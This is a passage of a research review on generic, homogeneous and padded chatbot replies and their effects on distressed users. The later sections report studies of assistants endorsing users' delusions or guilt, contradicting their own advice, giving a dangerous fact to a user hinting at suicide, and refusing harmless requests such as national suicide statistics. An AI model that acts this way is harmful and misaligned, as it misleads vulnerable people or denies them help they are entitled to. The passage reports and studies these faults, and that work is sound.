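| Filtered data and tuned settings | 10.8% | 69.3% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Human replies | – | – | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Filtering alone helped much less than tuning. It raised METEOR, which measures overlap with human replies, by 0.5 points, while tuning raised it by 5.1. Csaky and colleagues had reported a larger gain from filtering. Khayrallah and Sedoc suspect the results differed because the earlier models used a vocabulary of whole words instead of pieces of words.

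The fall from 71.5% to 4.7% on training messages is less impressive than it looks, because the tuned model still ranked "I don't know." above the recorded reply for 64.3% of messages it had not seen. The winning settings suggest that the model memorised its training replies, which would lead it to score them highly. Those settings turned off most of the dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. The measure on training messages therefore doesn't distinguish learning to converse from memorising replies.

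The measure also doesn't show whether the probabilities are right. Khayrallah and Sedoc treat a high score for "I don't know." as a sign of a fundamental problem in the model. But with whole-reply probabilities, the perfect model of the 1,000 replies would fail 960 of 1,000 comparisons, because it gives "I don't know" 40 times the probability of any specific reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc use the average log-probability per word, which can reverse the result. If "I don't know." counts as five tokens, its average is −0.64 (the logarithm of 0.04, divided by five), while a specific reply of 12 tokens has a higher average, −0.58. The same perfect model could therefore pass or fail depending on how long the replies are.

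Tuning hardly raised the ratings for interestingness, and in a direct comparison on 480 messages, judges preferred the tuned model 36.5% of the time and the ordinary one 36.3%. The model with both filtering and tuning scored 3.3 for interestingness but had the lowest coherence of the four. All four picked their replies by beam search with a beam of ten, so Khayrallah and Sedoc changed only the model. Their result fits the constructed case, in which a better model doesn't help a system that returns only the most probable reply.

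### What remains of each explanation

The objection to scoring replies by probability still holds, but in a narrower form. Picking the most probable output fails in translation and web text, and probably in conversation, as results from Serban and colleagues' film-script model suggested in 2015. Sampling addresses this more simply than the mutual information score does. But the probabilities also contain errors that don't come from any scoring rule, such as the probability the model gives the end marker at the start of a sentence.

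The evidence best supports the one-to-many view. The same kind of network has these faults in translation and on open-ended questions, but mostly not in inflection and grammar correction. This shows that having many good replies makes the most probable one a bad choice. It doesn't show that the network learns the wrong probabilities from such data, which is the assumption behind the entropy filter.

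The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less likely to rank an empty output as the most probable. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a larger translation model did so for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of the smaller one. But LLaMA-7B did so more often than a story model with 345 million parameters (70.7% against 28.7%), although their tasks differed. Fine-tuning on example answers cut LLaMA's rate by far more than greater size cut the translation model's.

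None of these experiments tests whether models lack knowledge or purpose. Such a lack could still explain why Khayrallah and Sedoc's tuned model was so much less interesting than people, but so could the beam search.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare how often people and models give generic replies to the same messages, some of which allow few answers and some many. They would collect many human replies to each message and draw the same number of samples from the model, without excluding any words. If, for example, "I don't know" makes up 4% of both the human replies and the samples, the model's probabilities are right on this point and the fault lies in how replies are picked. If it makes up 4% of the human replies but 15% of the samples, the model has learned to be vaguer than people are.

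Varying one thing at a time would then show why the excess occurs. If it grows with the number of good replies while the amount of data stays constant, that would support the one-to-many view. If it shrinks in larger models, or with more conversations, that would support the view that the early models were too small. If it disappears once the model receives the facts that the human repliers had, the model lacked knowledge. Judges would also have to rate the samples, since a model could match the human rate of "I don't know" and still say little in its other replies.

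Most of the cost is in collecting human replies. With 100 replies to a single message, an estimate of a true 4% rate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Pooling 50 replies to each of 200 messages would narrow it to roughly half a point. DailyDialog could not supply these replies, because most of its messages have only one recorded reply.

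## Whether today's assistants still give empty replies

Current assistants rarely fall back on "I don't know". The large post-trained models that came after LaMDA usually give replies that are specific to the message, and arena voters favour such replies. Researchers now look for other faults. In one recent benchmark, assistants wrote long replies to messages that contained no request.

The newer complaint is that replies are now empty in a different way. It covers three faults, which need separate evidence because an assistant can have one without the others. Homogeneity is sameness across many replies. Stock phrasing means that replies to different messages open, close or sympathise in the same words, and templated empathy is the kind that matters most to people in distress. Padding is length without content.

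### Fifty replies to the same question

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made the best-known case that assistants' replies are too much alike. They took 100 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots in WildChat and used nucleus sampling to draw 50 replies to each question from each of 25 models. They compared the replies by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes from the texts. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

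For 79% of model-question pairs, the model's 50 replies to the question had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and some shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of iPhone cases. Two models from the Qwen family gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

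Pairs of replies drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues caution that these pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline. The replies in a random pair usually answer different questions, so they tend to have less in common than two descriptions of iPhone cases, which will both mention phones whoever wrote them.

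Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from replies shared by the original researchers. They compared replies that answer the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the replies by idea and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Depending on the method, 20% or 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A score above 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence of repetition than it looks, but such scores were still about two or three times as common in the original study as in the stricter baseline. That baseline may also be too high, because it consists of model replies, and if assistants share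 a style, even their different ideas will look similar.

When Jiang and colleagues plotted the replies to "Write a metaphor about time", they saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model list what each reply compared time to. Of 750 replies from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with some replies offering several metaphors. Of 2,150 replies from Jiang and colleagues' own collection, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% anything related to weaving. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, and the replies were more alike than it implied.

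The example also suits the Hivemind claim unusually well, since time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might choose the same metaphor nearly as often as models do. Neither team has human replies to compare with the models' replies. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

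### Stock phrases and padding

Embeddings say little about phrasing. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style, on replies from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they calculated the average distance between two replies from the same model ($D_{\text{same}}$), between replies from different models to the same prompt ($D_{\text{diff}}$), and between random replies ($D_{\text{rand}}$). They combined the three as

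$$N = \frac{D_{\text{rand}} - D_{\text{diff}}}{D_{\text{rand}} - D_{\text{same}}}.$$

An $N$ of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and an $N$ of 0 means that they differ as much as random replies do.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole reply | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
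| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models give similar content in different words. Each model has its own stock openings and closings, which it uses very regularly. Someone who uses one assistant every day would notice them, though they might seem refreshingly different to someone comparing assistants.

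Replies can also contain stock details. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative from a model trained on human preferences. The doctor often had the same name, and she is Dr. Amelia in both of the stories printed in the paper.

The most direct evidence of padding comes from YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* It has 304 prompts that need only a short reply, each paired with a reference reply, the shortest that would do. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the length of the reference reply. Sixty of the prompts are nonsense, bare acknowledgements or vague openers, such as "...", "ok" or "fix this". The reference reply to "..." is "Could you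 clarify your question?"

Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy, with a median excess of 18 characters on these 60 prompts. GPT-5.2, which ranked ninth overall, wrote 190 characters too many, or about 30 words, and several models added much longer unsolicited material. Newer models also tended to add facts to simple answers. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's size and other details.

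Newer models are only slightly wordier. Across 57 models with known release dates, wordiness and date had a correlation of 0.21, so the date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. GPT-5 gave the shortest answers to factual questions. YapBench measures only length, and a person who asks about Jupiter may be glad to learn its diameter. Extra text is more clearly empty when the user's message makes no request, because there is nothing for it to answer. In these replies the assistants break Grice's second maxim of quantity by saying too much, whereas the models of 2015 broke the first by saying too little.

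Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models used more words when they were less certain, and longer answers were often less accurate. If that holds generally, today's assistants may sometimes pad their answers where older models would have replied "I don't know."

### How a 60% majority becomes a 98% habit

Training on human preferences can make replies uniform even when the people who rate them are divided. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model turns such comparisons into scores, usually by assuming that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds of preferring one answer:

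$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405.$$

The next step trains the assistant to earn a high score but charges it for moving away from the model it started as. The charge is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, and the trained one gives A with probability $q$, training maximises

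$$q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_B - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.5}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$, and therefore

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the assistant would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds of A are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives A about 98% of the time. Even if the starting model had given A only 10% of the time, the trained assistant would still give it 86% of the time.

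Slocum and colleagues argue that the same process would make an assistant settle on one of two synonyms when raters have no strong preference between them. An exact tie would leave the starting odds unchanged, so raters must prefer one at least slightly, but at $\beta = 0.01$ a split of 51 to 49 is enough to produce the same 98%.

The variety therefore disappears at a different stage than in 2015. The early networks kept some of it in their probabilities, but beam search discarded it. Here training has already concentrated the probabilities, so a system that samples from them faithfully will still produce A 98 times in 100, and nucleus sampling can't restore B.

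The formula describes the best possible result of training, which real training only approaches. Following the majority is also often useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers attribute much of that to random error, which a majority vote removes. Following the majority does harm when both answers are reasonable and the raters want different things.

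In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models towards one side of everyday choices that divide cultures, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group. When trained on example answers, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability and left the new default mostly in place. Because the training data was one-sided by design, the experiment does not show how much deployed assistants have changed in these ways.

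### The stage at which variety disappears

Post-training usually has several stages, and preference training is only one of them. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on example answers. Next may come direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and then reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after every stage in Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish each intermediate version. They drew 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and averaged the embedding distances between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

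| Version | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training can't be the main cause in this family. The Think version had lost most of its variety before preference training began, and in the Instruct version DPO accounts for about a third of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest the cause is the example answers used in training. Two other AI models wrote those for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of Think's first training stage, so it had to regain variety that the earlier training had removed.

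The narrowing affects meaning far more than wording. On a story-writing task, a score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This change could have looked like an improvement on distinct-n. An automatic judge also preferred stories from both post-trained versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred those from the version trained only with reinforcement learning about half the time.

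Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. They used models with seven billion parameters from a single family, so the order of the losses may differ in other models. Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they traced Olmo 3 and another family, Tülu 3. Each family acquired its own response conventions during fine-tuning on example answers, and the content of their replies became more similar during DPO.

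Training on examples can also widen a model's range of replies. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four small assistants on people's answers to three large social surveys. They divided the chance that two independent answers from a model to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match. In the example of the 60% majority, two people agree with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and two replies from the trained assistant agree with probability 0.97. The ratio is about 1.9, so the assistant offers roughly half as many effective choices as people.

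Three of the four assistants started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys, and with enough human answers all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. A model that predicts people's answers well enough must therefore vary about as much as people do.

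This agrees with the Olmo results. Fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its examples, which is small if two AI models wrote them all and larger if thousands of people did. However, survey answers and short programs are simpler than conversation, and a developer who wants a helpful assistant doesn't usually want it to answer like a random member of the public.

### Are models growing more alike?

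Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared models from different providers that came out at about the same time. On a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, such as a shoe, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 open-ended questions from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The decline appeared in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different selections of models.

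Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026, and reached a different conclusion. The distance between replies from the same model changed significantly on 22 of their 25 measures, and fell on 17 of these. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and rose on 14 of these. They conclude that each model's replies have become more alike, but that different models have not become more like one another.

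The studies' findings disagree less than their conclusions do. Qiu and colleagues also found models converging when measured by embedding, where the distance between them fell by 10%. The distance rose on other measures, but several of the largest increases concern form, such as stock closings (up 169%) and reply length (up 32%). Counting how many measures rose or fell weights them all equally, although in the study's own test with human annotators, similarity of meaning affected judgments of overall similarity much more than similarity of form did. The evidence on meaning is split, because the sentence-by-sentence measure showed models moving apart by 9.6%. That measure agreed better than embeddings with the annotators' judgments of meaning (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42, on 90 pairs of replies).

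Embedding distances have a further problem when a study draws only one reply per model, as Patel and colleagues did. For two models that vary equally, the average distance between their replies to a prompt is

$$D_{\text{diff}} = 1 - (1 - D_{\text{same}})\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two models' average embeddings. Suppose (the figures are invented) that $c$ stays at 0.9 while each model becomes more repetitive, so that $D_{\text{same}}$ falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The distance between the models then falls from 0.28 to 0.19, although their typical replies are no closer than before. Greater repetition within each model, which Qiu and colleagues found on most measures, can therefore look like convergence between models.

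The size of the fall also depended on the prompts, and was much larger on the test of unusual uses than on the real questions. Replies to that test are lists of ideas, which Patel and colleagues embedded as single texts, so a change in list length could change the score even if the ideas stayed the same. Neither study held model size constant, and Qiu and colleagues left out most of the largest commercial models because of the cost of sampling them.

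To establish the trend in sameness, researchers would need many replies from every model to every prompt, several kinds of prompt, and a measure checked against human judgments of whether two replies make the same point. Only human replies to the same prompts can show whether the current level of sameness is too high. Schaeffer and colleagues name both lines of work as the most valuable next steps. Using replies that people wrote before chatbots became common would avoid the contamination that spoiled their pilot.

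### Asking for variety and training for it

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety in replies depends on the task. Different answers to a factual question mean that some are wrong, and a safety rule should hold every time, but creative writing and open-ended questions benefit from a range of replies. One message can call for both consistency and variety. For example, replies to someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain should agree about safe doses and drug interactions but still offer a range of treatments.

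The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities before it samples. When Slocum and colleagues raised it to 1.4 for their doctor stories, the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code.

Rewording the prompt is safer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. Among replies that the language model could classify, the strongest wordings cut the share using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable replies roughly doubled. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

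A user can also ask for several answers at once. In the set of 750 metaphors about time, 132 replies offered several to choose from without being asked. Of the 37 different comparisons in the set, 26 appeared only in these lists. The models could evidently produce the rarer metaphors, but seldom did when giving just one. Schaeffer and colleagues cite verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers, as one of the prompt techniques that earlier researchers had found to increase variety. A list is longer, though, and the extra answers may be padding for someone who wanted one good line.

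In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best solution to climate change in 64 different wordings, then sorted the answers into 48 topics to see which became more or less prominent after post-training. They also had four commercial models brainstorm as widely as possible before answering, and tested a model that its developers had fine-tuned on climate questions. They report that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives.

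Getting varied replies through prompts takes work from the user, or from a company that rewrites the prompts behind the scenes. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues therefore call for changes to training as well as better sampling. Slocum and colleagues propose one such change. The KL penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its replies varied, so they give each effect its own weight. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, a weight of $\alpha$ on variety makes the odds of A $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, twice the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the assistant gives A 88% of the time instead of 98%, and if $\alpha$ is 1, it gives A 60% of the time. In tests on a model with seven billion parameters, this method increased variety with less loss of quality than raising the temperature did. Values of $\alpha$ well below 1 worked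 best, because quality declined when training favoured variety too strongly.

Dierking and colleagues' method, stance-distribution matching, lets the developer set the mixture directly. It uses a language model to classify the perspective each reply expresses, and trains the assistant for high reward while keeping the perspectives close to a chosen distribution. In their experiments, the reward rose on one value dimension while the balance of views on another moved closer to its target. Someone still has to choose the target. It could be the raters' 60 to 40 split, but the raters may not resemble the people who use the assistant. An even split would give a view held by very few people as much room as one held by most.

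## What generic and inconsistent replies do to people in distress

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that she has hardly slept since her husband died, that she stopped taking her heart tablets two weeks ago, and that his death was her fault. A poor reply would only waste a turn in small talk, but here it could harm her, and how it harms her depends on what is wrong with the reply.

A generic reply to a bereaved woman who says she has stopped taking her tablets might be "I'm so sorry for your loss. Grief often makes it hard to sleep." This is kind and true, and it would suit almost anyone recently bereaved, but it doesn't mention the tablets. If she assumes the chatbot is a cooperative speaker in Grice's sense, she may conclude that stopping them wasn't serious and see no reason to tell her doctor. She would not have drawn that conclusion if she had received no reply.

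An inconsistent chatbot might urge her to ring her doctor that day and then, when she asks again in different words 20 turns later, assure her that a short break does no harm. She has no way of knowing which advice is right, and the second is easier to follow. An agreeable reply may leave her surer that she caused her husband's death. "It makes sense that you feel you let him down" sounds like comfort, but it implies that her version of events is right.

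Fluent wording hides all three faults. If the replies were garbled, she would know not to rely on them, but they are polished and sympathetic. She is also reading them alone, at a time when she is unlikely to check them.

### Provoking harm, agreeing with it and posing as an expert

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, set out the dangers for neural dialogue models such as DialoGPT, Meena and BlenderBot. They described three effects:

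- **The instigator effect.** The system itself produces harmful content, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 when it posted abuse about feminists.
- **The yea-sayer effect.** The system agrees with something harmful that the user has said. When someone told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues also named this effect after ELIZA.
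- **The impostor effect.** The system gives unsafe advice in a medical question, an emergency or a conversation about self-harm, where the user needs an expert.

An example of the impostor effect comes from earlier research on voice assistants. Someone taking a strong opioid painkiller asked Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, labelled with the person's back pain, and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until ten. Siri had given no advice about alcohol, but the person assumed that its reply must answer the question. The researchers who recorded the exchange judged that the misunderstanding could have been fatal.

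Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and modelling may fix the instigator effect, but that a system must recognise a dangerous situation to avoid the other two. "I agree with you!" becomes harmful when it follows a hateful remark, so judging it requires seeing the previous message. They add that the usual chatbot tests measure how human or engaging replies seem and do not directly measure safety.

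One of the remedies they review deliberately uses generic replies. A second model checks each message and reply, and when it detects something unsafe, the system returns a stock response. In the comparison they cite, this prevented offensive replies better than the alternatives did. But a stock response can't respond to what a distressed person has disclosed, so a chatbot can avoid saying anything dangerous and still fail to help.

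### Disclosures that receive a standard answer

Assistants still give such replies. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a RAND Corporation study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handled questions about suicide. The chatbots were largely consistent on questions that the researchers rated as very low or very high risk, but varied on those in between. Some of their caution was misplaced. Gemini would not directly answer even a question about national statistics, and ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which gives no help to a person looking for it. ChatGPT and Claude also tended to give direct answers to some questions when the researchers thought they should not have.

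In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants adjust their advice to what a person discloses. They rewrote the items of two standard questionnaires, for depression and for anxiety, as 840 short messages covering 42 symptoms at four levels of severity. For insomnia, the messages ranged from "I've been sleeping well" to a report of lying awake for long stretches in the middle of the night. They sent the messages to eight language models and recorded when the replies recommended a mental health professional, another kind of clinician or a helpline.

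The models recommended seeking help far more often for a mild symptom than for none, but they differed widely in how closely their recommendations tracked severity beyond that point. Guidelines for mental health first aid, which teach ordinary people to support someone in distress, imply that referrals should become more frequent as symptoms worsen or last longer. If a model gives the same advice to seek help for every symptom, the advice doesn't tell the user how urgent her situation is. Benson and colleagues don't treat a high referral rate as a sign of a good reply, since nobody has established what the right rate is.

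Emotional symptoms such as sadness led to more referrals to mental health professionals and helplines, while physical symptoms such as dizziness led to more referrals overall. Referrals fell substantially when the researchers told the models to play a fictional character. They took the character descriptions from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and chose characters with over 100 million chats each. A persona that makes a chatbot more consistent can therefore make it less likely to refer a user who needs help.

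### Replies that clinicians would reject

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, compared models' replies with clinical standards. They drew requirements, such as not colluding with delusions, from ten guidelines and manuals used to train therapists. A psychiatrist on the team then wrote ten test statements, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each statement came with a yes-or-no question about the reply. For example, one speaker wonders why everyone is acting normally "when I know I'm actually dead", and the question is whether the reply tells the speaker they are probably alive.

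Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models stayed below 80%, even though their instructions summarised the guidelines. They did best on mania, where nearly every reply was appropriate, and worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately about 45% of the time. None of the models told the speaker in the example that they were alive, and all of them asked to hear more. ELIZA's "Tell me about boats" also invited the speaker to continue, but here the invitation leaves a delusion unchallenged. Noni, a chatbot on a therapy platform, went further and sympathised with the speaker's "difficult feelings after passing away". Noni and four other publicly available therapy chatbots replied appropriately about half the time.

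A user whose message hinted at suicidal thoughts asked GPT-4o for a fact that could be dangerous in that context. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, recommended a mental health professional, and then supplied the fact. Each part of the reply fluently answered part of the message, but the reply contradicted itself and could do harm.

Ten statements are too few to estimate how often models fail in real use. In most tests, Moore and colleagues also placed the statements in the middle of real therapy transcripts, where they could seem abrupt. But the therapists' score suggests that the standard was reasonable.

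In a separate test of stigma, the same researchers described fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday worries, and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o's answers were stigmatising 38% of the time and the largest Llama model's 75%, but no model's answers stigmatised the person with everyday worries. Stigma from a clinician leads to worse care and misdiagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it talks to a person with the condition.

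Newer models still have these faults. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), 12.0% of GPT-5's replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful, compared with 44.0% for GPT-5.1 and 29.0% for GPT-5.2, so later releases were not reliably safer. The same study measured 0.4% for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, but others should repeat this comparison before anyone relies on it. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures behaviour linked to users' delusions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.3 for endorsing a delusion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.2. Both scored about twice as high for misrepresenting their own sentience, which could matter to a user who already believes that the chatbot is alive.

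### Contradictory guidance as the user grows more upset

The best evidence on contradictory guidance comes from simulated conversations. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who justify something they have done wrong. In half of the conversations, the simulated user followed a script of rising emotion, from mild confusion through blame and frustration to weary detachment. Five chatbots took part in 2,980 conversations, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded whether each conversation contained a breakdown.

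In one published example, a chatbot tells a user who has damaged a shop's property that "It's not a huge deal". Two turns later it says the user must take full responsibility, and later still it offers to apologise to the manager itself. In another breakdown, a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word. Deng and colleagues use the term "superficial empathy" for a third pattern, in which a chatbot said it was sorry to hear of the user's struggles and then immediately stated a general rule about stealing.

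Rising emotion made breakdowns more common. GPT-4o's rate rose from 64.4% to 76.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 78.9% to 90.9%. The comparison is more informative than the rates themselves, which are probably too high. Gemini also found breakdowns in 84% of the conversations that started from harmless situations, before any scripted emotion. A majority of three human coders accepted 92% of its labels in a sample, but the coders agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

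Further training for emotional support made one Llama model slightly warmer, but also slightly less willing to challenge the user and much more repetitive. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, scored its empathy at 6.81 out of 10, up from 6.47 for the original model, and its ethical guidance at 6.38, down from 6.58. Its replies within a conversation also overlapped with one another about twice as much.

All the chatbots in this study are old, and its users are wrongdoers making excuses, not people who are ill or grieving. The results show that contradictory advice becomes more likely under emotional pressure, but they don't show how often a bereaved or suicidal user would receive it.

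### Agreement that readers don't notice

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined agreement in a newer model, GPT-5.6. The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, and had the model reply to each one three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's account of what happened and who was to blame.

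A reply soothes a widow if it tells her that her guilt is understandable, and endorses her guilt if it tells her that she is right to feel guilty. Soothing behaviours appeared in 80% to 93% of replies and endorsing behaviours in 19% to 40%. Whether a reply soothed was almost unrelated to whether it endorsed.

GPT-5.6 gave more soothing replies when told to act as a friend or a therapist than when given no instruction. As a friend, it also endorsed users' interpretations more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed them slightly less. As a therapist, it reframed more and endorsed slightly less. Posts that vented received more endorsement than posts that asked for advice. A user who treats the assistant as a friend and wants to vent is therefore the most likely to have her interpretation confirmed.

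Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to look for the same behaviours in 90 of the replies, and compared their judgments with those of two clinically trained annotators. The two experts agreed on 30 endorsements in the 60 replies they coded, and a majority of the lay raters noticed 18 of these (60%). The lay raters found the replies about equally helpful whether GPT-5.6 had played a friend (an average of 2.87 out of 4) or a therapist (2.78).

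The 60% figure comes from only 30 cases, so the true rate could lie anywhere between about 42% and 75%. That range includes the 67% of reframing that the raters noticed, so endorsement may not be especially hard to notice. The experts themselves agreed much less about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about soothing (0.80). The finding about helpfulness is more reliable because the researchers specified in advance how small a difference they would count as equal. A developer who relied on such ratings would have no reason to prefer the therapist's replies to the friend's.

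Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement isn't always a fault. Someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear it. The study also didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show that endorsement left people worse off.

### A template for empathy

Comforting replies are also more alike than they appear one at a time. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the phrases of supportive replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person wrote, validating their feelings, giving advice and describing a similar experience of one's own. Each reply then becomes a string of letters. With X for an expression of sympathy, P for paraphrase, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information, most replies by language models begin with the pattern

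`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

A question mark means the item is optional, square brackets mean any of the letters inside, and a plus sign means one or more. The full template continues with further sympathy, validation, encouragement or new ways of seeing the problem, alternating with more advice. A reply may stop after any stage.

The researchers first applied the template to replies to 101 Reddit posts. It matched 83% to 90% of the replies by three language models and 40% of those by people with a background in psychology. In the replies it matched, it covered at least 82% of the tactics. Because they had built the template from these same replies, they tested it again on replies to 1,000 other posts, using newer models. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the most popular human ones.

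The drop from 40% for trained writers to 6% for Reddit commenters is at least partly because the template has no place for talking about oneself, which 68% of the commenters did and the models in the first test never did. The second sample therefore shows that models and Reddit users comfort people differently, but it may exaggerate how varied human comfort is. The trained writers' 40% suggests that learning to give support makes people more formulaic too, though Gueorguieva and colleagues can't rule out that some of these writers used a language model.

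In the first test, readers nevertheless gave the models' replies average empathy ratings between 4.14 and 4.20, against 3.71 for the human ones. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews of such comparisons, in which the AI scored higher in 19 of 19 measured effects and in 13 of 15 studies. Other research has found that people rate the same reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it.

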